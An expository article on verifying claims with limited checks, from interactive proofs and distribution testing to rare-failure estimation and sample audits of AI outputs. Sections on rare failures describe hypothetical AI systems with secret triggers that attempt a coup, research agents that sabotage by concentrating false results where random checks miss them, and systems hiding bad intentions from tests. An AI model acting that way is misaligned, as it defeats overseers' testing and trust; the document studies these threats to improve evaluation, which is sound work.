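The second condition covers even provers with unlimited computing power who know the entire object. The first applies only to honest provers, so a rejection may just mean that the prover was careless or uncooperative.

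One simple protocol works for every property. The prover sends a copy of the whole object, and the verifier checks that the copy has the property and compares it with the original at random places. At ε = 1%, that takes the clerk's 299 queries. The drawback is that the message is as long as the object.

The palindrome hint and the full copy are both written proofs, each a single message from the prover. Gur and Rothblum showed that a written proof can require exponentially fewer queries than testing alone, and that a conversation with the prover can require exponentially fewer still. But for some properties, even a written proof whose length is a fixed fraction of the object's length barely reduces the number of queries.

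### Checking a claimed score

Suppose a company says its model answers 80% of the questions in a huge question bank correctly. An auditor wants to reject the claim if the true share is 75% or less, and she has to pay an expert to grade each answer. Working alone, she would need about 750 graded answers to keep both error probabilities at 5%.

Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, describe a protocol that moves most of this work to the company. With numbers filled in, a version of it goes like this:

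1. The auditor picks 10,000 questions at random and sends the list to the company.
2. The company runs the model on all of them and returns a grade for each answer.
3. The auditor rejects if the company marked fewer than 7,900 answers correct.
4. Otherwise she picks 84 answers at random from those marked correct, has the expert grade them, and rejects if any is wrong.

If the true score is 80%, an honest company fails step 3 less than 1% of the time and never fails step 4. If the true score is 75%, there is about a 1% chance that more than 7,600 of the sampled answers are correct. Otherwise, to reach 7,900, the company must mark at least 300 wrong answers as correct, which is 3.8% of those it marks correct. The 84 regraded answers include none of them with probability 0.962^84, or 3.9%. The company therefore passes with the false claim less than 5% of the time, as long as it must return its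 grades before learning which 84 the auditor will check.

The saving grows as the margin shrinks. With a margin of one percentage point instead of five, the auditor would need about 17,600 graded answers if she worked alone but only about 430 with the company's help, while the company would grade 250,000. For a margin g, the auditor's share is of order 1/g and the company's is of order 1/g². Couteau and colleagues prove that she needs at least order 1/g, and that the two together need at least order 1/g².

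A company whose model's accuracy falls inside the margin can still cheat. If its model is right 78% of the time, it needs to falsify only about 100 grades, and the 84 checks miss all of them about a third of the time.

An honest company may also disagree with the expert on some answers. If they disagree on 1% of answers, spread evenly, there is a 57% chance that 84 regraded answers contain at least one disagreement, so step 4 rejects most honest companies. Couteau and colleagues give another protocol that tolerates disagreement, as long as the margin is more than twice the average disagreement. Here, the five-point margin shrinks to an effective three points, and the number of regraded answers rises about 2.8 times, ignoring constants.

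If the questions have to come from real users, the auditor must collect on the order of 1/g² of them herself, and interacting with the company cannot reduce that number. If a public program generates them, a lottery result announced after the company has fixed its model can determine which questions the program produces. The company then grades a single set, and any number of auditors can check it with little work. However, the score applies only to generated questions, and the guarantee fails if the company can change the model after seeing them.

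### Shorter proofs for harder properties

Without a prover, a tester must read a constant fraction of a system of equations modulo 2 to tell whether it is solvable or far from solvable. A prover can help by writing down a solution. If every assignment breaks at least 10% of the equations, checking 29 random equations exposes a false solution with at least 95% probability. However, the solution contains one bit per variable, so a system with a million variables requires a million-bit proof.

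Rothblum and colleagues found a way to shorten such messages. Their protocol works for every property that a computer with many parallel processors can decide very quickly, including whether these equations can be solved. For an object of n bits, it uses about √n queries and √n bits of communication, ignoring smaller factors. For n = 1,000,000, that is about 1,000 of each.

The protocol encodes the object x as a low-degree polynomial whose value at a random point typically depends on all of x. An earlier interactive proof reduces the claim "x has the property" to a claim that this polynomial has a certain value at a certain point. The verifier can't check that value without reading all of x. Worse, x may be close to another string whose polynomial does have the claimed value at that point.

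The verifier therefore runs the reduction many times in parallel and gets a list of points and values. If x is ε-far from the property, no string within a smaller distance η of x has the property. With about ηn points, up to logarithmic factors, it is very unlikely that any of these nearby strings matches the whole list. So x is η-far from every string that matches, and a second protocol can detect this with about 1/η queries. The number of queries times the length of the messages is about n, and the verifier can choose η; a larger η means fewer queries but longer messages. Goldreich notes that under reasonable cryptographic assumptions, this product can't be much smaller for some properties.

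The protocol needs many rounds of messages. A two-round version takes about n^(3/4) queries, or 32,000 for a million bits. Rothblum and colleagues proved that, for some properties, the queries and communication in any two-round protocol must add up to at least about √n.

### Hiding where a sample came from

In distribution testing, the prover's main advantage is that it has seen far more samples than the verifier. The verifier protects itself mainly by hiding where its own samples came from.

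The simplest case is a claim that a source is uneven. Suppose a critic says that the bank's login codes are 25% from uniform. The auditor tosses a coin to decide whether to show the critic a code from the bank or one she picked uniformly at random, then asks which it is. If the critic is right and knows the distribution, the best guess is correct 62.5% of the time. If the codes are uniform, the two kinds have the same distribution, so nobody can do better than 50%. She repeats this 180 times, regardless of how many codes are possible, and believes the critic if at least 102 guesses are correct, which keeps both error probabilities below 5%.

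The bank's own claim, that its codes are close to uniform, is harder to verify. An auditor working alone needs order N/log N draws to check it, and the same number to estimate the entropy or the number of codes in use. Chiesa and Gur's *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* began the study of proofs for such claims. In their basic protocol, the bank sends the probability of every code, and the auditor runs an identity test on the list with order √N draws. She can then calculate the entropy, or any other property of the distribution, from the list.

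*Verifying The Unseen* (Herman and Rothblum, 2022) also reduced the message to about √N numbers. The auditor sends the bank a list of codes, tossing a secret coin for each one to decide whether to draw it from the generator or pick it uniformly at random. The bank replies with the probability of each code.

A code with probability 2/N is twice as likely to come from the generator as from a uniform pick. So about two thirds of the codes that the bank tags with 2/N should have come from the generator, and the auditor knows how many did.

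Suppose the generator is fair, but the bank says that the generator uses only half of the codes. The bank then has to tag some codes with 2/N and the rest with 0. If it knew which codes came from the generator, it could tag all of those and half of the others with 2/N, and the shares would be correct. But a fair generator's codes look exactly like uniform picks, so whichever codes the bank chooses, only about half of those tagged 2/N come from the generator, and so do about half of those tagged 0.

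Checking the shares doesn't catch every lie. Suppose half of the codes are three times as likely as the rest, but the bank tags every code with 1/N. Half of the tagged codes still come from the generator, as they would if the tags were correct. So the auditor also has to check whether codes with the same tag are equally likely, for example by counting repeats.

Once the tags have passed, they show roughly how many codes have each probability. That is enough for any property that doesn't depend on the codes' names, such as entropy.

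### When the prover sees every coin toss

An auditor who can't keep secrets, or who wants others to be able to follow what she did, can use a public-coin protocol, in which her messages are only random choices and she draws her samples after the conversation ends. Herman (2024) showed in *Public Coin Interactive Proofs for Label-Invariant Distribution Properties* that about N^(2/3) samples are enough in this case.

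Suppose the auditor sends 100,000 different codes, picked uniformly from the million. The bank tags each with 1/N. She then draws two fresh samples of 100,000 codes each from the generator and makes two checks.

The first check is to count how often the codes she sent appear in a fresh sample. If the tags are right, they should appear about 10,000 times in total. A generator that makes half of the codes three times as likely as the rest passes this check, because the average probability is still 1/N.

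The second check counts three-way matches, in which a code she sent appears in both fresh samples. Their number depends on the average of the squared probabilities. A fair generator gives about 1,000 matches and the uneven one about 1,250, a difference far larger than chance would explain. If the average and the average square are both right, the probabilities can't vary much, so most of the tags must be right.

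If each list has s codes, a fair generator produces about s³/N² three-way matches, so the first ones appear when s is about N^(2/3). The auditor must handle very common codes separately, but she can find them herself in an ordinary sample.

For N = 1,000,000, leaving out constants, logarithms and the dependence on the distance, the options are:

| Help from the prover | Samples | Numbers sent by the prover |
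|---|---|---|
| None | 70,000 | none |
| Full description | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Tags, secret coin tosses | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tags, public coin tosses | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Nobody knows whether a public-coin protocol could work with √N samples and messages of similar length. Chiesa and Gur proved that the number of samples times the length of the messages must be at least of the order of the number of samples a tester needs without a prover, which doesn't rule out √N for both.

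Giving the verifier stronger access also reduces the number of samples it needs. *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles* (Biswas, Bun and colleagues, 2025) allows the verifier conditional sampling, which reduces the number to a power of log N.

### Keeping the samples private

Mixing real samples with uniform picks hides which are which, but it still gives the real ones to an untrusted prover. That may be unacceptable if each sample is a patient's diagnosis. In *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties*, Du, Tankala and colleagues (2026) require that adding or removing one record change the probability of any outcome of the conversation by at most a factor of e^α, apart from a tiny allowance. For α = 0.1, that is a change of about 10%.

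The private protocol adapts Herman's public-coin protocol, whose messages reveal nothing about the samples. Only the final verdict could leak information, so the verifier adds random noise to its counts. One record can affect many three-way matches if its value is common, so the verifier first checks privately that no value is too common. The protocol needs about (N/α)^(2/3) samples. Ignoring constants, at α = 0.1 privacy multiplies the number of samples by about 4.6, compared with 10 for a general-purpose method.

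Secret coin tosses stop helping when the privacy requirement is strict. With s samples and a privacy parameter α below about 1/√s, which is 1% for 10,000 samples, a private two-message protocol has a public-coin equivalent that uses about the same resources. At that level of privacy, the verifier's message hardly depends on which samples it drew, so a prover who knows the distribution can work out a likely message without receiving it.

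A revision in November 2026 withdrew another part of the paper, a protocol in which the prover committed to a list of probabilities and the verifier looked up the probabilities of a few items. But those items were the verifier's own private samples.

### Is this hypothesis nearly the best?

Suppose a contractor gives a bank a rule for predicting defaults that is wrong 12% of the time. The bank can confirm the 12% with a modest sample. It is much harder to confirm that no other rule of the same type would be wrong only 8% of the time. Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff formally defined this task, known as PAC verification, in 2021. Even if the prover (the contractor) lies, the verifier (the bank) must either reject or end up with a hypothesis whose error is within ε of the best in the class. The aim is to use less labelled data than learning would take.

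In one setting, the prover can ask for the label of any input, while the verifier has only random labelled examples. The verifier sends the prover questions, chosen so that it already knows some of the answers.

In July 2026, Bun and colleagues linked this task to their tests against limited distinguishers. These tests compare how often samples from two sources satisfy each rule in a chosen class, and define the distance between the sources as the largest difference. For example, a hospital might want to know whether some small decision tree picks out a group that is overrepresented among patients with a disease. With 100 yes-or-no features per patient, checking this takes far fewer samples than a full uniformity test.

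This distance is also easy to interpret. Mix equal numbers of draws from the two sources and ask the rules to tell them apart. The lowest error rate that any rule achieves is

1/2 − (distance)/2.

If the best tree is right 55% of the time, the distance is 10%. A training method's failure to find such a tree is good evidence that none exists only if the method is guaranteed to find one when it does exist.

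The prover sends a hypothesis together with a complete description of the distribution of labelled examples. The verifier tests the description against real examples, looking only for differences in the error rates of hypotheses in the class. If it finds none, every hypothesis in the class has nearly the same error under the description as in reality. The verifier can then use the description alone to work out whether the prover's hypothesis is nearly the best, though the computation may be slow.

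For hypotheses that label an example positive when one measurement falls in any of k separate ranges, the verifier needs order √k/ε² examples, while learning takes order k/ε². With k = 100 and ε = 5%, that is 4,000 examples instead of 40,000, before constants. For k separate rectangles in the plane, the reduction is mostly theoretical. The verifier's bound grows as k^(6/7), which is about seven times smaller than k when k = 1,000,000, but the bound also includes a factor of (log k)², which is about 190 for the same k.

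A verification protocol can also be turned into a tester. The tester runs the protocol on real examples and plays the prover itself, answering as if the labels were coin tosses. If they are, the verifier accepts a hypothesis with an error near 50%. If some hypothesis in the class predicts the labels noticeably better, the verifier must either reject or return one that does. Verification therefore can't use far fewer examples than this kind of testing. For a class of VC dimension d, an earlier lower bound shows that such testing needs at least on the order of √d/ε² examples when nothing is known about the inputs, so a prover can reduce the number of examples by a factor of at most about √d.

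### What an honest proof costs

The prover often has to do far more work than the verifier saves. In Herman's protocol, an honest bank needs about N samples to work out the tags, which is more than an auditor would need to test the codes without the bank's help. The arrangement makes sense only if the bank can draw samples much more easily than the auditor can, or already has the data. Bun and colleagues assume that the honest prover knows the whole distribution, and they don't try to keep its messages short.

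Amir, Goldreich and Rothblum's *Doubly Sub-linear Interactive Proofs of Proximity* gives proofs in which an honest prover also reads only a small part of the object. Such proofs exist for the share of ones in a string, and for every property that a program can decide by reading the string once with a fixed amount of memory. Couteau and colleagues' protocol is of this type, since the company grades only a sample of the question bank.

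The same saving is impossible for many claims about distributions. According to Couteau and colleagues, Herman and Rothblum proved that an honest prover that draws far fewer than N samples can't usefully help a verifier check that a source is uniform. So a bank that wants to reduce its auditor's work on a million login codes has to draw on the order of a million codes itself.

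## Why random checks miss rare and concentrated failures

A prover's help reduces the work of checking, but the check still only has to reject objects that are far from correct. If one entry in a million is catastrophically wrong, the object is still very close to correct, so a tester with ε = 1%, or even 0.01%, may accept it.

Suppose a company checks random answers from an AI system before releasing it, and each answer has the same small chance p of a catastrophic error. The chance that m checks find at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^m:

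| Failure rate | 300 checks | 3,000 checks | 1 million checks | Failures expected in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 95% | almost 100% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 26% | almost 100% | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.03% | 0.3% | 63% | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00003% | 0.0003% | 0.1% | 1 |

If a model fails once in a million uses, 3,000 random checks will all come back clean 99.7% of the time, yet a billion uses will produce about 1,000 failures. By the rule of three, a tester would need about three million clean checks to rule out that failure rate with 95% confidence. Choosing the places to check more cleverly can't reduce this number by much, because Fischer's lower bound is of order 1/ε, where ε is the failure rate. To do better, the tester needs something beyond yes-or-no checks, such as the probabilities inside the model or an assumption about how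 failures are distributed.

A popular system can quickly reach a billion uses. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure happens about 2,500 times a day. Safety training doesn't remove the problem. According to *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), undesirable outputs are often common in freshly trained models, and later training only makes them improbable.

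### Chance, triggers and hiding places

The table assumes that failures occur at random. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get thousands of harmless answers and then a harmful one. Suppose every prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer. A company that tries 100 prompts 300 times each makes 30,000 checks and has a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer.

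Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 always gets a harmful answer and the rest never do. The overall rate is the same, but the same 30,000 checks have only about a 1% chance of finding a failure, because repeating a harmless prompt adds nothing. The company should try 30,000 different prompts once each, which brings the chance back to 95%. But the result holds only while people use those harmful prompts as rarely as they came up in the test, and if someone publishes one, thousands of people may use it the next day.

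In the worst case, someone has put the failures where checks are least likely. This can't happen when checks are uniform over a fixed list, because a given number of errors is then equally hard to find wherever they are. It can happen when the inputs used in testing differ from those in real use. *Low Probability Estimation*, a post by a former Alignment Research Center researcher, gives an extreme example that it credits to Paul Christiano. An AI system behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, and then attempts a coup. Testers who don't know the factors can't write a prompt containing them, so more random tests won't help.

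### When a low average is enough

After 3,000 random checks that find no errors, a firm can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.1%. If an error costs $20 to fix, the expected loss is then at most two cents per use, which is small enough to ignore. But if an error costs a billion dollars, the same bound allows an expected loss of a million dollars per use.

When a single failure would be ruinous, the relevant measure is the chance of any failure over the system's whole life. To keep that chance below 1% over N uses, the failure rate has to be below about 0.01/N. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300·N checks with no failures, or about 300 checks for every time the system will be used.

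Developers therefore have to argue that no single error is ruinous, or find evidence other than random checks. Such arguments appear in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debates in which another AI system points out flaws in its answers. The argument has four main claims:

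- the agent has become good at the debate game;
- an agent that is good at the game is mostly honest;
- the agent will not become much less honest once in use;
- the setting tolerates some errors.

The last claim makes "mostly honest" good enough. Suppose the agent produces 1,000 results, each with an independent 1% chance of being false. The chance of sabotage is below one in a quadrillion if it takes 50 false results, but above 99.99% if it takes only one.

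The argument depends heavily on errors occurring independently. An agent that chooses when to err could put all ten of its expected false results into the experiments that matter most, and a random sample of its work would still show an error rate of 1%. The setting would then have to tolerate the ten worst errors the agent could make, which is much harder than tolerating ten typical ones. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is "not strong with current techniques".

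*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work of this kind for justifying a system after its developers have built it. Safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. Here, that would mean designing the setting so that no single answer can do ruinous damage, for example by requiring a second person to approve irreversible steps. A low average error rate would then be much stronger evidence that the system is safe.

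### Illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a public index of about 5.8 billion web images (Fortune, 2023) that developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that it included child sexual abuse material. The investigation found more than 3,000 suspected images and confirmed just over 1,000 of them, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024).

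That is about one confirmed image in 5.8 million. Someone checking 3,000 random images would have had a 0.05% chance of finding one. For a 95% chance, they would have needed to check about 17 million images, which takes 200 days without a break at one image per second. Even if finding a suspected image also counted, they would have needed to check almost six million. By the usual measure of distance, the dataset was more than 99.9999% correct.

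The investigators found the images by comparing a file's hash, a short code computed from the file, with a list of hashes of images already known to be illegal. Each comparison takes so little computation that nobody has to rely on a small sample. But an illegal image that hasn't been identified before isn't on the list, so matching can't show that a dataset is clean. According to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023), the investigators also examined only a subset of the files, so the true number of illegal images is probably higher.

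The small share is a poor measure of the harm. According to Fortune, the Stanford group believes that the images probably make it easier for AI tools to generate harmful pictures, and that they reinforce the abuse of real victims who appear repeatedly. LAION, the nonprofit behind the index, took it down and later released a version with thousands of links removed.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

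Nobody has a list of every harmful answer a language model could give, but a tester can measure how likely a prompt is to produce one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer to it shows some unwanted behaviour. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, the prompt nearly always looks harmless in a single check, but the probability still shows some risk.

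Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that for large n,

−log Q(n) ≈ C·n^(−b),

where C and b are constants. They estimate both by fitting a straight line, on suitable scales, to the ten largest elicitation probabilities in the test.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability (the chance that it produces harm) above 10^−8, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−4. The exponent halves, from −8 to −4, when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If this continues, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of about 10^−2, and the riskiest of 100,000 will produce harm about one time in ten, even though no prompt in the test came near to doing so.

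Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. In most experiments, this was the probability that a prompt would produce one specific harmful output. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the riskiest ones.

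The riskiest prompts may not follow a regular pattern. A secret trigger can have an elicitation probability of 100% while every other prompt is harmless, and the test would not reveal it. The experiments also covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, with test prompts drawn from the same source as the later ones. Jones and colleagues defend the forecast with extreme value theory, which shows that the largest values from a wide range of distributions follow one of three patterns. They also suggest updating the forecast while the system is in use, which would catch some changes in what users ask, but neither answer covers the secret trigger.

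*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) also reported good forecasts, using 30% of 7,725 harmful prompts to predict risks in the other 70%. This test was fairly easy because the prompts included 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions, and a random split puts versions of almost every question on both sides.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proposes training agents to make the pattern more regular. It splits each set of training tasks into a small part for making the forecast and a large part that stands in for real use. It then trains the agent so that results on the small part predict the worst case in the large part.

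### Sampling from an altered model

Another approach, called importance sampling, is to make failures common on purpose and then correct for it. The tester draws answers from an altered model, which gives each answer y probability q(y) instead of the original model's p(y). Each harmful answer counts as p(y)/q(y) instead of 1, and harmless answers count as 0. The average over all the draws estimates the original failure rate.

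For example, suppose half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each of these is five million times as likely as under the original model. Each harmful answer then counts as one five-millionth of an answer, so the estimated rate of harmful answers from the original model is one in ten million. The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

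The altered model may learn only some of the ways to fail. If the original model has two equally likely ways to fail and the altered one almost always fails in the first way, most estimates will be about half the true rate. Very occasionally, a sample will fail in the second way, and its enormous weight will make the estimate far too high.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, create the altered model by adjusting the original's parameters. Training rewards the altered model for moving towards the failure and penalises it for departing from the original's word choices. The penalty rises when a few answers begin to carry most of the weight in the estimate.

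The main test was to estimate how often a given word appears in a short text by GPT-2 Small or Gemma-2, two fairly small models. Such events can be as rare as one in a billion, and their true rates are easy to calculate from the probability the model gives the word at each step. For 50-token texts and events with rates between one in 100 million and one in ten million, the method needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten of the true rate in 95% of runs, while direct sampling needed 92 million. With the training of the altered model included, the method was about 950 times as efficient as direct sampling.

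Words are a favourable case because the model's own probability for the word shows which way to adjust the model. When the event was three given words appearing in any order, the gain was at most 11-fold with training included, and direct sampling took less computation for the more common combinations.

To test for a real failure, someone first has to define it and find a signal that leads towards it. Yang and colleagues say the signal can be rough. If the failure is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, the signal could reward delete commands alone, and answers would still count as failures only if they met the exact definition. But they acknowledge that they can't tell from the weights they observe whether the altered model has missed some way to fail.

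*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* raises the separate objection that importance sampling deliberately causes many failures during testing. This matters little when the failure is a rude word, but an agent with access to real systems could do damage during the test.

### Following up the promising beginnings

Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged and devote more of their samples to answers that look likely to turn harmful. Their method, the weighted ensemble, comes from physics, where researchers use it to simulate rare events such as protein folding.

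Suppose a tester starts 1,000 answers, each with weight 1/1,000, and pauses them after a few words. Ten look risky, with a combined weight of 1%. The tester continues 500 copies drawn from those ten, each with weight 1/50,000, and 500 copies drawn from the other 990, which share the remaining 99%. If five of the risky copies end in harm and nothing else does, the estimated failure rate is 5/50,000, or one in 10,000. At that rate, a tester using 1,000 ordinary samples would have only about a 10% chance of seeing any failure.

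The estimate is correct on average however the tester groups the answers, but poor grouping wastes samples. In a test on toxic children's stories with a failure rate of about one in 80,000, the best grouping used the model's internal activations early on and a toxicity score later, and it needed about half as many samples as direct sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score throughout took more samples than direct sampling, because the first few words rarely show whether a story will become toxic. Even with the best grouping, the estimates from 40 runs varied by more than the failure rate.

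A twofold gain is small compared with the 950-fold gain from an altered model, though the tasks were different. The weighted ensemble's samples also remain useful if the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made failures almost seven times as common. When they reused the old samples, the versions that grouped by internal activations were off by 1% to 2%. Two methods that steer the model towards the original event gave estimates about 60% too low, because they had rarely produced answers that counted as toxic only under the lower threshold.

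Like importance sampling, the method needs a way to recognise the failure, which here is a score for how harmful an answer is. The best version also needs access to the model's internals. An outside auditor without that access can group by the score alone, which keeps the estimate correct on average but may save few samples or none.

### Judging the estimates

The usual ways of scoring these methods' errors can be misleading. Yang and colleagues point out that under relative squared error, an estimate ten times too high gets a penalty of 81, while an estimate of zero gets only 1. A method that always reports no risk would therefore score better than one that is somewhat too cautious. Under a logarithmic score, by contrast, a single estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty.

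Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose an adjustable penalty. If the true probability is q and the estimate is p, the penalty is

∫ (t − q)·(t + s)^(−α) dt, taken from t = q to t = p.

The small number s keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and α determines how much worse it is to guess too low than too high. With α = 2 and a negligible s, an estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7 and one ten times too high gets 1.4. With α = 1.5, the two penalties are equal.

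The choice of α can change which method scores best. Parulekar and Liu tested estimators on three small language models, using events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. With α = 1.5, their own method scored best on two models and tied on the third. With α = 2, an older method scored best because it tends to overestimate. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous system may prefer the older method, even though it is less accurate.

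Computing the penalty requires the true probability, which Parulekar and Liu's benchmark took from about four billion runs for each type of input. A developer can therefore use the penalty to choose an estimator on problems with known answers, but not to check the estimate for a catastrophe whose probability nobody has measured. An estimator that does well on single words may still do badly on sabotage.

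### Estimating risk without finding a failure

All of these methods run the model and observe what it does. The Alignment Research Center wants to use the model's internal structure to estimate the risk of failure, even when nobody can find an input that causes one. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is 0.01^20, or 10^−40, which is too small to measure by sampling.

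In the simplest version of the method, the tester extends the network with a final detector that flags catastrophic outputs. The tester then describes the inputs by their averages and how they vary together, and approximates how each layer changes this description. The description after the last layer gives the probability that the detector flags an output.

The approximation can be badly wrong. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no value from the input, and the next layer computes the same value again and compares the two. They always match, but a method that doesn't keep track of how the first value was computed treats them as independent coin tosses and estimates a 50% chance of a match. The center considers this layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed for reasons like this and presents it mainly as an illustration. When it described the programme, its methods had not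 yet beaten importance sampling in experiments.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu et al., May 2026) has since made progress on a simpler problem, estimating a network's average output. It shows how to do this for certain networks with less computation than sampling takes. The theorem covers networks with random weights, and holds on average over those weights as the layers become very wide. Trained networks have weights that are far from random, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the models people use.

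*Low Probability Estimation* raises the more basic problem that a model's failure rate depends on what prompts people write, which nobody can find out by studying the model. Suppose a model fails only on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 test prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in one prompt in 125 billion. If they always occur together, the rate is one in 5,000, which is 25 million times higher.

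According to the post, the center replies that the estimate only has to be as good as the model's own knowledge. If the model has learned that unkind prompts are often untrue, the method should find that in the model's weights. The center also argues that a rough estimate may be enough to expose a system that is hiding bad intentions. Such a system will occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity, so it should be much more likely than a harmless system to cause a catastrophe in testing.

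This doesn't solve the RSA-2048 example, because the correct factors would be astronomically unlikely to appear in any set of test prompts the center could describe. The center acknowledges this and hopes later methods will account for whatever information the AI system has about the inputs it will receive. The post's author spent a year there trying to understand what it would mean to have as much information as the training process does, and still can't explain it.

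## Designing and reading a sample audit

Catastrophes too rare to sample need special methods, but most audits are about ordinary mistakes, and an auditor can learn a lot about those from a few thousand reviews. Suppose an online shop's AI system wrote a million answers to customers last quarter, and the shop can pay for 3,500 expert reviews. An auditor has to decide whether the answers were good enough. She sets aside 500 reviews to check the reviewers, leaving 3,000 for the sample. She would follow the same steps for a million AI-written code changes.

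### What counts as a wrong answer

The obvious unit to count is a single answer, but some mistakes are visible only in context. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that took orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one scenario, a customer with items already in the cart mentions a dairy allergy and asks to confirm the order anyway. A reviewer who doesn't know what is in the cart would see nothing wrong with a friendly confirmation. The shop's auditor therefore counts single answers but has reviewers read each conversation up to the answer.

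She also writes down that an answer is wrong if it says something false about a product, a price or the shop's rules, or leaves out something the customer needed to know. Reviewers easily overlook omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer found 71, and the seven errors that no system found were all omissions.

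If the definition is too vague, two experts who judge the same 50 answers will often disagree. Finding this out before the audit wastes less work than finding it out during the audit.

### Where to draw the line

A wrong answer costs the shop $20 on average. Sending every customer a fresh answer from a slower, better system would cost $1 million, which pays off if more than 50,000 of the million answers are wrong, so the upper threshold ε₂ is 5%. The shop would be content with a 3% error rate, so ε₁ is 3%. Distinguishing 3% from 5% takes about 1,000 reviews if the probabilities of a false pass and a false failure are both 5%.

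A smaller δ would help little here. If the true rate is close to 5%, resending and not resending cost about the same, so a wrong verdict costs little. A batch with 10% wrong answers has almost no chance of passing.

Dangerous answers, such as advice to mix two cleaning products that react with each other, need to be treated as a separate property with a much smaller ε. Even if reviewers found none in a uniform sample of 3,000, the million answers could still contain about 1,000 of them.

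To check the thresholds, the auditor can ask the shop's managers what they would do if the rate were 2%, 4% or 6%. If they would do the same thing in all three cases, the thresholds are wrong or the audit is unnecessary.

### Freezing the batch

Before drawing any random numbers, the auditor exports all million answers with their conversations, computes a hash of the file and gives the hash to someone outside the shop. If anyone changes the file later, the hash will no longer match. She then draws the sample using a public source of randomness, such as a lottery result. If she drew the sample first, someone could correct or delete the chosen answers before she read them.

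If a sampled answer has no readable record, the auditor counts it as wrong, because the shop could otherwise hide mistakes by losing files. Thirty missing records in a uniform sample of 3,000 would add one percentage point to the error rate.

She also has to decide how to count repeats. In *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning*, Li (2026) froze a set of reasoning tasks, kept every raw response, and counted a failure only after review. In one comparison, 26 apparent failures came from just 13 different prompts, and review confirmed failures on 12 of those prompts. Li counted prompts because the aim was to discover different failures. If 500 customers get the same wrong answer, the shop's auditor counts 500 failures, since each one costs $20.

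### Correcting an AI judge

An AI judge can read all million answers. Suppose it flags 8% of them as wrong. In a trial on answers that experts had already checked, it flagged 80% of the wrong ones (its detection rate, or sensitivity) and 5% of the right ones (its false-alarm rate, which is 1 minus its specificity). If a share θ of the answers is wrong, then

flagged share = 0.80·θ + 0.05·(1 − θ).

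Solving for θ gives

θ = (flagged share − false-alarm rate)/(detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (8% − 5%)/(80% − 5%) = 4%.

So 40,000 answers are wrong. The judge caught 32,000 of them but also flagged 48,000 correct answers, so most of its flags were false. False alarms make up an even larger share of flags when mistakes are rare, which *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes as the main problem with an educational company's AI judges. With one wrong answer in 1,000 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, at least ten out of eleven flags are false.

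The judge's two rates are estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. If the trial covered 1,000 right answers and 200 wrong ones, the 95% margin around the corrected 4% is about ±1.8 percentage points, even though the judge read the whole batch. Nearly all of that margin comes from uncertainty in the false-alarm rate. If that rate were really 6%, the corrected figure would be 2.7%.

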